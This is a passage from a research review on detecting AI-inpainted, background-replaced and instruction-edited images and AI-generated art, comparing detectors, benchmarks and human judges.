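| Standard inpainted image | Yes | Yes | No | 89% |
| Inpainted image with the original background restored | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
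| Image from RePaint, which edits pixels directly | Yes | No | No | 10% |

Removing all the generated content from a standard inpainted image lowered the rate by only one point, while restoring its background lowered it by 78. Nobody edited the photographs in the second row. Labeling them "fake" is still correct under the any-AI rule, but it is a false alarm under the meaning rule.

Other detectors also flagged photographs that had only been through the autoencoder. DDA flagged 94% of them, and SPAI, which responds more to an image's content, flagged 61%. DDA's result is unsurprising because its developers trained it to label such reconstructions fake. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (2025), the paper on DDA, reports that another detector, SAFE, flagged 93% of reconstructions that look identical to the originals.

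The seam made little difference to accuracy, which differed by at most three points between versions with and without one. Accuracy also stayed between 53% and 62% across seven ways of blending the edge. This evidence is incomplete, since no version had a seam but neither of the other two traces, and RePaint is a different generator. But most of these detectors were trained on wholly generated images or reconstructions, which have no seam, so there is little reason to expect them to detect one as face-swap detectors do.

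The team also measured how far each step of inpainting shifts the frequency spectrum of the background. The full process shifted it by 18.4 units, and the autoencoder round trip alone shifted it by 17.9, or 97% of the total. The diffusion process therefore contributes almost nothing to the change outside the mask.

In another test, the detectors were given only part of each image. Corvi2023 was 95% accurate on just the background of the standard versions, the same as on the whole image. It was about 75% accurate on the generated region alone, whether or not the background had been restored, so the generated content does leave usable traces. One detector built on CLIP was more accurate on the region alone (88%) than on the whole standard image (66%), which suggests that the surrounding pixels dilute the evidence.

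### Are small edits simply hard to detect?

Most edits in the experiment were small. The median mask covered about 4% of the image, and 76% of masks covered no more than 20%. The detectors might have failed because the edits were so small.

If only size mattered, small edits would be hard to detect with either background. The next table shows B-Free's recall by edit size.

| Share of the image edited | Standard | Background restored |
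|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 95% | 51% |
| 10–20% | 98% | 65% |
| 20–40% | 99.5% | 90% |
| More than 40% | 100% | 99% |

For the smallest edits, B-Free detected 95% of the standard versions but only 51% of the restored ones, although the generated regions were identical. The 44-point difference must come from outside those regions. But the objection is partly right, because size matters a great deal once the background is restored. A large edit contains enough generated content for B-Free to detect it without relying on the background.

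B-Free's overall accuracy of 81.1% hides this dependence on size. It caught only 56% of the restored fakes when the mask covered up to 20% of the image, but 96% when the mask was larger. Weighting these rates by how common each mask size is gives a recall of about 66%. Averaging that with B-Free's 98% accuracy on real photographs gives roughly the reported 81%.

B-Free still detects many small edits without the background trace. Its 56% on small masks is recall, and it wrongly flags only about 2% of real photographs, so its balanced accuracy is (56% + 98%) / 2 = 77%. Random verdicts with the same false-positive rate would catch only 2% of the fakes, so Nebioglu and colleagues overstate the failure when they describe 56% as a collapse toward chance. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues, 2024) reports that B-Free's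 training data includes inpainted photographs as well as reconstructions, which may be one reason it still detects these edits.

The background trace is also weaker in newer inpainting models. FLUX.1 compresses images into a larger code than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, and it changes the background less. Corvi2023's accuracy on standard images was 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 88% for FLUX.1. Across these two models, SDXL and RePaint, the correlation between background change and accuracy was 0.99, though four models is a very small sample.

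### What people notice

Restoring the background also made the edits harder for people to spot. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 participants 20 images each and asked whether each image was real or AI-edited. Participants recognized 63.8% of the standard inpainted images as edited and 56.2% of those with restored backgrounds, a statistically significant difference.

Participants did poorly, but better than guessing. The paper describes their 56.2% as close to guessing, but that figure is again recall, which counts only the edited images. They called 28.4% of the real photographs edited, so their balanced accuracy was about 64% with restored backgrounds and 68% without.

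The background mattered most when it contained a face. When the edit was away from the most noticeable part of the picture, restoring the background lowered recognition by 15.5 points for portraits but by only 0.6 points for indoor scenes. Autoencoders often distort faces in ways that people notice, such as a slightly changed eye, even when the edit is elsewhere.

When the background is restored, people have to judge the edit itself. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tested this by showing 59 participants edits made with FLUX.1 Fill and tracking their gaze through webcams. In one picture, the program replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, and in other versions it replaced the bed with an ottoman or a surfboard. Large edits, covering 25–40% of the image, held participants' gaze for 60% of the viewing time, compared with 16% for small edits, covering 5–10%. Size alone explains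 much of that gap, since even a random gaze would land on a larger region more often.

Whether participants then called the picture edited depended more on how plausible the edit was than on its size. Plausibility affected correct answers about three times as much as size did, and the effect of size was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. A plausible edit, such as a cat on a bed, can therefore go undetected even when a viewer looks straight at it.

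### What retraining recovered

If detectors depend on the wrong trace, developers could try training them on images that lack it. Nebioglu and colleagues did this with several standard networks, and the table shows the accuracy of one, EfficientNet.

| Training fakes | Standard | Background restored | Restored, unfamiliar model (FLUX.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 95.2% | 56.7% | 54.1% |
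| Half standard, half restored | 88.8% | 68.1% | 57.8% |
| One quarter standard, three quarters restored | 86.6% | 69.4% | 58.6% |

The mixed training recovered some accuracy on restored images from familiar models, but very little on images from FLUX.1. The best of the four networks, based on CLIP, reached 75.3% after training only on restored images. Each tenfold increase in data added about 7.5 points.

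Retraining B-Free on an equal mix raised its accuracy on restored images from 81.1% to 83.6% and its recall on small masks from 56% to 64%, with almost no loss on standard images. Retraining it only on standard images lowered its accuracy on restored images to 62.8%. This supports the diagnosis, because training on images with an altered background made B-Free depend more on that background. It is unclear how much the mix helps with unfamiliar models, because the paper gives two accuracies for the original B-Free on restored FLUX.1 images, 78.2% and 54.9%, without explaining the difference.

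The researchers conclude that detectors need a new design, not just more data. That is plausible, but these networks learned from one label per image, even when 96% of the image was a real photograph. Labels for individual regions could help without a radically new network.

### How detectors of synthetic images handle inpainting

In a larger test, reported in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors on real photographs and wholly generated images, but no inpainted ones. They then tested the detectors on about 337,000 inpainted images and 31,000 real ones, shrinking each image to the network's input size.

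All three detectors performed close to chance on edits covering less than 5% of the image, and much better on edits covering more than 20%. The best detector, built on DINOv3, did as well as it did on wholly generated images once the edit covered about 65% of the image. The DINOv2 version reached that point only when the edit covered more than 80%.

The study also compares types of inpainting, and its results seem to contradict those of Nebioglu and colleagues. The DINOv3 detector's AUC was 71% for masked inpainting, which changes only the marked region, and 60% for full regeneration. If detectors rely on traces in the background, full regeneration should have been easier to detect.

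The comparison is misleading because the two groups contain edits of very different sizes. The average mask covered 56% of the image for LaMa and MAT, which count as masked inpainting, but 5.5% for FLUX.1 and Adobe Firefly, which count as full regeneration. According to *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), Firefly also doesn't belong in the full regeneration group, because it pastes its edits into the original photograph.

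The 2024 TGIF dataset allows a fairer comparison because all its edits come from similar photographs and masks. On its fully regenerated images, the DINOv3 detector had an AUC of 96% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 92% for SDXL. When Pandolfini and colleagues added the spliced images, the overall AUC fell to 69%. This drop agrees with the restored-background experiment.

FLUX.1 is an exception that neither size nor splicing fully explains. When Mareen and colleagues tested 17 detectors on fully regenerated images only, B-Free's AUC fell from 100% on Stable Diffusion 2 to between 77% and 88% on FLUX.1. Only four of the 17 stayed above 80% on every FLUX.1 set. But Nebioglu and colleagues measured 96% accuracy for B-Free on standard FLUX.1 images. The two teams used different photographs and image processing, so FLUX.1's traces may survive some kinds of processing better than others.

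### How few pixels are left

Shrinking the picture makes small edits even harder to detect. In a 12-megapixel phone photograph, a typical edit covers 4% of the image, or 480,000 pixels. Many detectors shrink the picture to 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels, which leaves only about 2,000 pixels for the edit, a patch about 45 pixels wide. Shrinking also combines roughly 240 original pixels into each new one, which removes most of the fine texture that could distinguish generated content from the camera's.

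If the detector's encoder divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, as DINOv2 does, the edit fills about 10 of 256 squares. A score that summarizes all 256 will depend mostly on the genuine ones.

DinoLizer, the localization method by Doi and colleagues, avoids this by moving a 504-by-504-pixel window across the picture. In a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel photograph, a square edit covering 4% of the image is about 205 pixels wide, so it fills about 17% of a window that contains all of it. The method scores each small square separately and averages the results where windows overlap.

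Normally, a sky that has been through the autoencoder is labelled "not inpainted", so the autoencoder's traces appear in both classes and the network trains on contradictory examples. Doi and colleagues also gave DinoLizer three classes: real, autoencoded and inpainted. Adding the autoencoded class raised the average overlap between the predicted region and the true mask from 0.51 to 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match.

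### Finding the edit by contrast

Restoring the background hides an edit from one kind of detector but makes it easier for another to find. Many localization methods look for a region whose noise or compression differs from its surroundings. Splicing creates this contrast, but full regeneration removes most of it by passing the whole image through the same decoder. Mareen and colleagues tested several of these methods on edited images. The table gives the F1 scores, here calculated per pixel rather than per image.

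| Method | Spliced | Fully regenerated |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

These scores don't measure how often the methods would mark a region in an untouched photograph. CAT-Net looks for JPEG traces, so its result may also depend on how the files were prepared. Doi and colleagues reported a score of only 0.23 for it on images from the earlier TGIF dataset, on which TruFor scored 0.80.

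Anyone can remove the contrast afterwards by processing the whole picture with another network. When Mareen and colleagues enlarged the spliced images with an AI tool and shrank them again, TruFor's score fell from 0.78 to about 0.21. Ordinary enlarging and shrinking lowered it far less.

Training TruFor on fully regenerated images raised its score on them from 0.14 to about 0.75, but this can teach it another shortcut. In one example, a version trained only on replaced objects correctly marked a regenerated tennis racket, but it also marked the racket when the edit was a rectangle in the background. Adding randomly placed edits to the training data reduced this problem.

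A method that examines each part of an image can detect small edits. In *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer*, Kumar, Jain and Kainz (2026) slightly weakened the fine detail of a whole picture and measured how much DINOv3's features changed in each square. Without any training on fakes, this method ranked edited squares above untouched ones with an AUC of 90.3% on 80 edited images, compared with 91.2% for a method trained on masks. In 26 of the images, the edits covered 2–8% of the picture, and the method failed badly on only four of those.

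But the same squares already stood out in the unedited photographs, with an AUC of 69.7%, probably because people tend to edit objects rather than empty background. Kumar and colleagues also scored the marked squares only on edited photographs, so the results don't show how many squares the method would mark in an unedited one. A single threshold for marking squares suited some photographs much better than others.

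## Replaced backgrounds and edits made by written instruction

Inpainting usually changes a small part of a photograph. Replacing the background keeps the subject, such as a chair for sale or a man faking an alibi, and changes everything around it. An edit by written instruction can affect even more of the picture, because the model may also redraw parts the user didn't ask it to change.

### Five ways to change a background

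Uluirmak and Kurban introduce BG-REAL, a benchmark of 25,624 images, in *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026). They started with 2,485 photographs in which one subject covers 10–60% of the picture and changed the backgrounds with five techniques.

The simplest technique cuts out the subject and pastes it onto a donor image, a real photograph of another place. The second adds harmonization, in which a network adjusts the subject's colors to suit the new scene. In the third, Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpaints everything around the subject from a text prompt, and the program then puts the original subject back with a soft edge. The fourth uses IC-Light, a model that generates a background and redraws the subject under matching light. The fifth keeps the scene but removes or inserts one object.

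| Technique | Pixels of the subject | Pixels of the background | Main trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor background | Original | From another camera, resized | Seam, with different noise and light on each side |
| Donor background, harmonized | Original detail, new colors | From another camera, resized | Seam and different noise, but better-matched colors |
| Generative inpainting | Original, put back afterwards | Generated | Generated texture, plus a seam around the subject |
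| Relighting | Redrawn | Generated | Generator's trace across the whole picture |
| Local removal or insertion | Original | Mostly original | Small generated patch |

### Harmless versions of each edit

People also apply some of these steps, such as resizing, to genuine images. As with inpainting, a detector could therefore catch many replaced backgrounds by responding to the processing rather than the replacement itself.

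To test for this, Uluirmak and Kurban made three harmless versions of their photographs, which they call matched controls. For the first, they pasted the subject onto a resized copy of its own photograph. For the second, they put the photograph through an autoencoder round trip and then restored the subject. For the third, they ran the harmonizer on the untouched photograph. All three count as authentic in BG-REAL because they show the original scene, although the last two would count as fakes under the any-AI rule.

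All versions of a photograph also share one file format and JPEG quality. In the benchmark's first release, the authentic images were in a lossless format, while the controls and most fakes were JPEGs. A simple classifier given only file properties, such as format and size, flagged 30% of the authentic images and every control. The difference in format had made detectors look more sensitive to harmless processing than they were.

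### Results on BG-REAL

Seven detectors, used as published, had AUCs between 50.4% and 74.5% on the main test set. Training the 2025 localization method Mesorch on BG-REAL raised its AUC from 74.2% to 94.6%. The team's detector, BG-RIFT, reached 94.5%. Two detectors designed for pasted backgrounds and pasted people did worse, at 79.7% and 66.9%, even though they received the subject's exact outline.

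The next table gives the AUC for separating each type of edit from its own controls.

| Technique | TruFor, as published | B-Free, as published | Mesorch, as published | Mesorch, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor background | 91.4% | 80.4% | 89.2% | 98.6% |
| Donor background, harmonized | 88.6% | 77.9% | 85.3% | 98.3% |
| Generative inpainting | 58.7% | 79.4% | 54.9% | 97.3% |
| Relighting | 48.3% | 87.1% | 78.1% | 98.6% |
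| Local removal or insertion | 59.8% | 11.3% | 66.3% | 77.7% |

TruFor and Mesorch, both trained on splices, did well on images with donor backgrounds. The controls for those images also have a cut edge around the subject, so the two methods probably respond to the mismatch between two photographs rather than to the edge alone.

B-Free's 11.3% on local edits means it usually gave the harmless control a higher fake score than the real edit. The autoencoder changed the control's whole background, whereas the edit changed only one object. Uluirmak and Kurban conclude that B-Free responds to the autoencoder and not to the edit. That explains this result but is too strong as a general claim, because B-Free also gave images with donor backgrounds, which involve no generator, higher scores than their controls about 80% of the time.

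The false-positive rates measure how often unaltered pictures are wrongly flagged. The team set each threshold at the value that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of images.

| Photograph | B-Free, as published | Mesorch, as published | Mesorch, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 35% | 56% | 6% |
| Subject on a resized copy | 32% | 54% | 5% |
| Autoencoded background | 94% | 53% | 7% |
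| Harmonized colors | 44% | 59% | 5% |

Four of the seven published detectors flagged nearly every image at this threshold. A stricter threshold lowered the false-positive rates to 7–29%, but the detectors then caught only 21–67% of the fakes.

Fine-tuned Mesorch had low false-positive rates and caught 88% of the fakes, but it had been trained on backgrounds from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the related IC-Light. On backgrounds from generators it had not seen, its AUC against the matching controls was 99.3% for Kandinsky 2.2, 86.9% for SDXL and 84.0% for FLUX.1 Fill.

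The controls can also serve as training material. Uluirmak and Kurban added a penalty

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - (z_m - z_c)\right),$$

where $z_m$ is the detector's raw score for the manipulated image and $z_c$ is its raw score for the control. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the difference is 0.5 and so is the penalty, which disappears once the fake leads by at least 1. A second penalty keeps the control's score close to that of the untouched photograph. Together they raised Mesorch's AUC on local edits from 77.7% to 86.0% but made no clear difference to its overall accuracy or its results on new generators.

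BG-REAL doesn't include commercial editors or video-call software, and nobody rated how realistic the images look. Some have obviously wrong lighting or floating objects, so a skilled forger's work would probably be harder to detect.

### Which part is the forgery?

Suppose someone cuts a man out of a picture taken at home and pastes him onto a photograph of a railway station. BG-REAL marks the station as the edited region because the man's photograph was the starting point. Someone who started with the station and inserted the man could produce exactly the same pixels, but the mask would then cover the man. Cameras recorded both parts, and only the implied claim that the man was at the station is false.

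The published localization methods tended to mark the subject instead of the background. Uluirmak and Kurban call the methods' maps inverted because all six correlated negatively with the reference masks, with correlations as low as −0.42. This seems harsh for a donor background, since marking the subject is a reasonable way to describe a splice. Telling an investigator that the two regions have different origins would be more useful than declaring one of them fake. If a model generated the background, though, marking the subject is wrong, because the subject is the only part that a camera recorded.

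After fine-tuning, the methods marked the background correctly, but this is weak evidence that they detect editing. A program that outlines the subject and marks everything else gets a perfect score on every fully replaced background without using any trace of editing. On local edits, where the subject's outline doesn't show which area was changed, that program had an F1 score of 0.08, while the best fine-tuned method reached 0.44.

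### Editing by written instruction

An instruction-based editor receives a photograph and a sentence, such as "put this chair in a sunlit living room". Many of these editors use both to generate a new code for the whole image, which they then decode into pixels. Nobody supplies a mask, so the editor has no list of pixels to preserve or paste back.

The evidence therefore resembles that of a fully regenerated inpainting, not a spliced one. The trace runs across the whole picture, with no seam and little contrast between edited and unedited areas. It can show that a model processed the photograph, but not what the model changed.

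In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on local edits and scene changes made by Nano Banana, Google's image editor. No detector had an AUC above 58.0% as released, but three localization methods reached between 98.7% and 100% after fine-tuning on 10,000 edits.

To find out what the methods had learned, the team made several versions of each of 630 edits, all with the same resizing and compression. In one version, they restored the original content in the edited region and kept the editor's pixels everywhere else. In another, they pasted only the edited region into the original photograph. The table gives the AUC for separating each version from the original. The last column is for a vision-language model that the team trained to write a verdict and draw boxes around the edits.

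| Version | Contains the edit? | TruFor | MVSS-Net | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full output of the editor | Yes | 96.4% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Editor's output with the edit undone | No | 82.4% | 98.5% | 69.9% |
| Original with only the edit pasted in | Yes | 71.9% | 92.1% | 63.8% |
| Original with a harmlessly processed patch | No | 49.0% | 50.7% | 53.2% |

All three methods detected the picture with the edit undone more easily than the one containing the edit. This resembles the result of the restored-background experiment with inpainting. The pasted region in the third row also carries the editor's trace, so even those scores don't show that the methods respond to the changed content. The seam can't be the explanation, since the patch in the last row, which had none of the editor's pixels, was almost undetectable.

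The trace is also specific to the editor. When Qwen-Image-Edit carried out the same instructions on the same photographs, the AUCs of the three localization methods fell from 93–100% to 41–70%. Nano Banana adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to its pictures. Nguyen and colleagues don't know whether the methods learned the watermark, other effects of redrawing the picture, or both.

### DailyBench

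*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 detectors on about 48,000 edited images, including some from Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. In most cases, the team asked an editing model to remove one object or replace it with another of the same kind. FLUX.1 Fill, the only editor in the test that uses a mask, also repainted random rectangles covering 30% of the picture.

The table shows balanced accuracy for detectors used as released. The medians come from the 17 published scores for each editor.

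| Editor | Median | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill, random rectangle | 51.0% | 62.4% (B-Free) |
| FLUX.1 Fill, object | 50.8% | 64.0% (B-Free) |
| FLUX.2 klein | 50.6% | 65.5% (PROBE) |
| Step1X-Edit | 51.2% | 64.6% (B-Free) |
| Nano Banana 2 | 53.2% | 71.8% (OmniAID) |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 57.0% | 91.5% (PROBE) |
| GPT-Image 2 | 69.0% | 93.5% (ForgeLens) |

The typical detector was close to guessing on five of the seven sets. Jiang and colleagues don't report removals and replacements separately, so we can't tell from the benchmark which is harder to detect. The benchmark also has few edits from the two commercial editors, with 383 from Nano Banana 2 and 438 from GPT-Image 2.

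ForgeLens caught 87% of the edits made by one commercial editor, GPT-Image 2, but only 7% of those made by another, Nano Banana 2. B-Free caught just 3% of Nano Banana 2's edits.

The abstract reports that detectors that score over 90% on GenImage drop to 43–67% on these edits, but those figures are plain accuracies. Most of the sets contain more fakes than authentic photographs, so a detector that labels nearly everything authentic scores below 50%. The same detectors' balanced accuracies are still poor, at 53–71%.

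Jiang and colleagues suggest that edits are hard to detect because most of the picture is still real, though they say this needs closer analysis of the regions. The explanation doesn't fit editors that redraw the whole picture, and some results are evidence against it. PROBE, the detector that Cao and colleagues trained on realistic fakes, scored 82.5% on GPT-Image 2's edits but 61.5% on its wholly generated pictures. DDA scored 82.0% and 67.7% respectively. An edited photograph may resemble the reconstructed photographs in DDA's training data more than a picture generated from text does. Image size may also have affected the scores, because the authentic photographs in DailyBench are smaller on average than the fakes.

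Retraining the detectors on newer images, all wholly generated by Qwen-Image, didn't solve the problem. One detector, LTD, improved from 56.0% to 92.8% on wholly generated images from recent models, but scored only 60.6% on edits.

### Changed pixels and meaningful changes

Researchers need a reference mask to score how well a detector locates an edit, and an instruction-based edit doesn't come with one. They can make a mask by marking every pixel that differs from the original by more than a set amount, or by marking the object or area whose appearance or meaning changed.

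These two maps can be very different. Suppose someone asks an editor to paint a parked car red. The car covers 5% of the picture, but the editor also lightens the sky by 12 brightness levels. BG-REAL's changed-pixel map includes any pixel that changed by more than 10 levels, so it would include the sky.

If that map covers 40% of the picture, including the whole car, the two maps have an intersection over union (IoU) of 5/40, or 0.125. IoU is the area that both maps cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A method that outlines the car perfectly would score 1 against the map of the meaningful edit and 0.125 against the map of changed pixels. A meaningful edit can also alter very few pixels, as when someone changes a 3 to an 8 on a price tag and a buyer reads the wrong price.

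*ManipShield* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 455,000 images made with 25 editing models and maps only the meaningful changes. Editing often alters pixels far beyond the intended target, so trained annotators compared 100,000 of the edits with their originals and drew boxes around the visible differences in content or appearance. They ignored changes a viewer wouldn't notice.

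Nguyen and colleagues instead had a program compare each pair for differences in color, structure and visual features. When two people reviewed 200 of the resulting masks, 33.5% of their ratings were "acceptable", 51.0% were "partly acceptable" and the rest were "unacceptable". Because some masks are inaccurate, even a method that located every edit correctly would lose points.

### How well methods find the edited region

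*LocateEdit-Bench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 231,000 edits made with Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. Each edit replaces an object, adds one or changes an attribute such as color. ChatGPT identified the object from the instruction, and the segmentation model SAM 3 outlined it to make the mask.

After training on images from all four editors, the best method had a mean IoU of 0.77. PSCC-Net and ObjectFormer, which Wu and colleagues say focus mainly on low-level anomalies, reached 0.62 and 0.60. The methods differ less in pixel accuracy (96% for the best and 91% for PSCC-Net) because most pixels lie outside the edit and are easy to classify. JPEG compression reduced the best method's IoU to 0.72.

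The best method was SegFormer, an ordinary segmentation network with no components designed for forensics. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding these edits requires understanding the picture's content. But their masks outline whole objects, which favors a network that is good at outlining objects and predicting which one someone would edit. All 24,000 test images contain an edit, so the scores don't measure how often a method would mark an object in an untouched photograph.

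The team also argues that edits are distinguishable because edited regions are darker and less colorful than their surroundings. But the original objects may have been darker too, so this comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the editing or from the choice of object.

When Wu and colleagues trained the methods on one editor and tested them on the others, the scores fell substantially. BAGEL's edits were the hardest to find.

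Nguyen and colleagues report much lower IoUs, at most 0.10 for methods used as released and between 0.29 and 0.35 for fine-tuned ones. The two studies use different masks, editors and amounts of training data, so we can't tell from the gap which methods are better. MVSS-Net had an AUC of 100% in the test where its IoU was 0.35. It separated edited pictures from authentic ones perfectly but located the edits poorly, as one would expect from a method that detects the editor's trace across the whole image.

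### Edits that look ordinary

A localization method may also rely on an edit looking strange. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* by having an editor replace the same object twice. One replacement suited the scene, such as an ordinary ceramic mug, and the other broke an expectation, such as a mug made of liquid. They collected 47,747 such pairs from 6,500 photographs and four editors, keeping only pairs whose edited regions overlapped with an IoU of at least 0.5.

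Nine localization methods were tested, without retraining, on photographs from three collections. In 26 of the 27 comparisons, their average IoU was lower for the plausible edits than for the strange ones. The best average was only 0.29, so the methods weren't good at locating the strange edits either.

The team checked whether the difference arose because strange replacements change more pixels or cover a larger area. Plausible edits were still harder in 25 of 27 comparisons when the team kept only pairs with similar amounts of pixel change, and in 26 when it kept only pairs with similar areas.

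As another check, human reviewers examined 500 pairs and found that the requested anomaly was visible in 372. In the other 128, the editor had failed to produce it. The table shows the average IoU in both groups for four of the methods.

| Method | Anomaly visible: plausible edit | Anomaly visible: strange edit | Anomaly not visible: plausible edit | Anomaly not visible: "strange" edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
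| FMAE | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| ObjectFormer | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| ForgeryTalker | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| TruFor | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

All nine methods did better on the strange edit when it contained a visible anomaly, but only three did when it didn't. The instructions requested an anomaly in both groups, so this is the strongest evidence that visible strangeness helps these methods. But an editor may also leave more generation errors when it draws something unusual, and the test can't separate the effect of those errors from the effect of the strangeness.

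Having a model describe what looks wrong doesn't reliably improve detection. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their vision-language model to give reasons before its verdict, its AUC fell from 93.1% to 53.1%. A version that gave its verdict first, and was trained with more weight on the answer, reached 87.2%.

The model's verdict did depend on the region it cited as evidence of an edit. When the team removed that region, the verdict changed for 77% of the edited pictures, compared with 37% for a random region of the same shape. The figures for false alarms were similar, 68% and 37%, so the model also based its verdicts on the cited regions when it wrongly flagged authentic photographs.

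## Human-made and AI-generated art

In the tests described so far, the authentic image was nearly always a photograph, so a detector could look for traces that a camera leaves and a generator doesn't. A digital painting has no sensor noise, because no camera recorded it. The artist may also have sharpened, resized and exported the picture in Photoshop, as may someone finishing an AI-generated picture.

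Content is also a weaker clue in a painting than in a photograph. A shadow that falls the wrong way suggests that a photograph is fake, but a painter may have put it there on purpose. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AniPrO*, point out that flat colors, exaggerated anatomy and distorted perspective are ordinary conventions of anime. An odd-looking arm may therefore be a generator's mistake or an artist's choice.

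| Cue | In photographs | In art |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise and camera processing | Expected in authentic images | Absent from digital paintings, present in photographs of physical ones |
| Impossible anatomy, light or perspective | Suggests a fake | May be a style or an artist's mistake |
| Large areas of flat color | Unusual | Normal in anime and cartoons |
| Patterns from upsampling or a decoder | Suggest a generator | Still usable, though resizing and overpainting weaken them |
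| Features from a pretrained vision model | Useful | Useful if the classifier has trained on art |
| Behavior of paint, pencil or ink | Not applicable | Useful if the picture is supposed to be a physical work |

A detector trained on everyday scenes can fail on art even when the same generator produced both kinds of image. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, trained a detector called DE-FAKE on pictures that Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) had generated from captions of ordinary photographs. It was 92.4% accurate on more pictures of that kind, but 50.3% accurate on pictures SDXL had generated from descriptions of artworks.

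### Patterns of intermediate size

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) examines what CLIP responds to in paintings. The study passed AI-generated paintings and works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington through CLIP, then calculated the directions in which their features varied most. The two groups largely separated along those directions, although the calculation used no labels. The same happened with newer generators such as FLUX.2 and gpt-image-1.5.

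Most of the separation between human-made and AI-generated pictures remained when Asperti removed the color or shrank the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels, so it can't depend mainly on color or fine grain. At 24 by 24 pixels it had largely disappeared. When a classifier saw only a random crop, its accuracy was 51.6% if the crop measured 10% of the picture's shorter side, 76.3% at 20% and 94.3% at 40%. The distinguishing patterns therefore seem to be larger than a brushstroke but smaller than the whole composition, though Asperti could only partly identify them.

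Some of the difference may come from how the museum photographed its paintings. Asperti tried to rule out file format by re-saving every image as a PNG, which left the CLIP features unchanged. But PNG is lossless, so re-saving would have preserved any compression traces already in the pixels. The patterns are also easy to disturb. Altering pixels by at most 5% of the brightness range, which is barely visible, moved AI-generated paintings far along the main direction.

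### Artists and detectors on the same pictures

Ha and colleagues made the first broad comparison of how well people and detectors tell AI-generated art from human art. They collected 280 works from 53 artists, 40 in each of seven styles: anime, cartoon, fantasy, oil and acrylic, photography, sketch and watercolor. A program captioned ten works from each style, and five generators used the captions to make 350 images. The researchers cropped signatures out of the human works because AI images often lack them.

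Each participant judged 20 pictures. The table leaves out "not sure" answers from both people and detectors.

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 crowdworkers | 59.2% | 59.3% | 40.8% |
| 3,803 professional artists | 75.3% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| 13 expert artists | 83.0% | 85.4% | 20.8% |
| Hive | 98.0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| Optic, maker of AI or Not | 90.7% | 98.9% | 24.5% |
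| Illuminarty | 72.7% | 95.3% | 67.4% |
| DIRE, best of six versions | 55.4% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| DE-FAKE | 50.3% | 44.0% | 41.8% |

Illuminarty's accuracy looks similar to the professional artists', but it labelled two-thirds of the human works AI-generated, so its balanced accuracy is only 64%. DIRE labelled almost everything AI-generated. Its developers had trained the six versions on images of bedrooms and faces and on ImageNet photographs, not on art.

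Hive labelled none of the 280 human works as AI-generated, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 1% for art of this kind. The experts' figures are much less certain. They are consistent with 16 mistakes on 77 human works and 18 on 123 AI images, so their actual false-positive rate could be from about 13% to 31%.

The crowdworkers' result is typical. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports about 58% for people judging another art collection, AI-ArtBench. Results vary widely between pictures, however. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), 66% of viewers thought a person had made the AI picture "Leafy Lane", but only 16% thought so of "Giant Ship", which was made by a person.

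Experts and machines made different mistakes. The experts looked for inconsistencies, which human artists also produce. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, a window latch's shadow was slightly out of line with the latch. The experts took this as a sign of AI, but it was apparently the artist's mistake.

Hive's mistakes depended more on the generator. It caught every image from SDXL but only 91% of those from Adobe Firefly, the newest of the major generators at the time. Ha and colleagues suspect that Hive had seen fewer Firefly images in training. The experts also did worst on Firefly, with a recall of 65%, perhaps because they too had learned to recognize images from more familiar generators.

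Hive was also easier to mislead with small changes to the pixels. Many artists use Glaze, a program that makes faint changes to a picture to stop AI models from imitating its style. When the researchers applied Glaze to AI-generated images at high strength, Hive's recall fell from 96.8% to 67.6%. Its false-positive rate on human works treated the same way was only 3.2%. In a separate test at medium strength, the experts caught 91.0% of the AI images and Hive caught 79.4%.

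Ha and colleagues recommend combining the two, and tested a pairing that used the more confident verdict when Hive and an expert disagreed. On pictures treated with Glaze, the pair scored 92.5%, compared with 87.1% for Hive and 84.8% for the expert. But on untreated pictures the pair scored 92.2%, below Hive's 98.0%, and wrongly flagged 8.1% of the human works. An expert's help seems worthwhile only when someone may have altered the picture to avoid detection.

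The experts also explained how they would recognize the six AI images that most often fooled professional artists. In a supposed watercolor, white lines ran over dark ones, which transparent paint can't do. A sketch mixed the marks of pencil and charcoal. The experts already knew these pictures were AI-generated, so their explanations don't show that they would have identified them without being told. A person painting on a tablet can put white over dark with a digital watercolor brush, so this cue rules out a physical watercolor but not a human artist.

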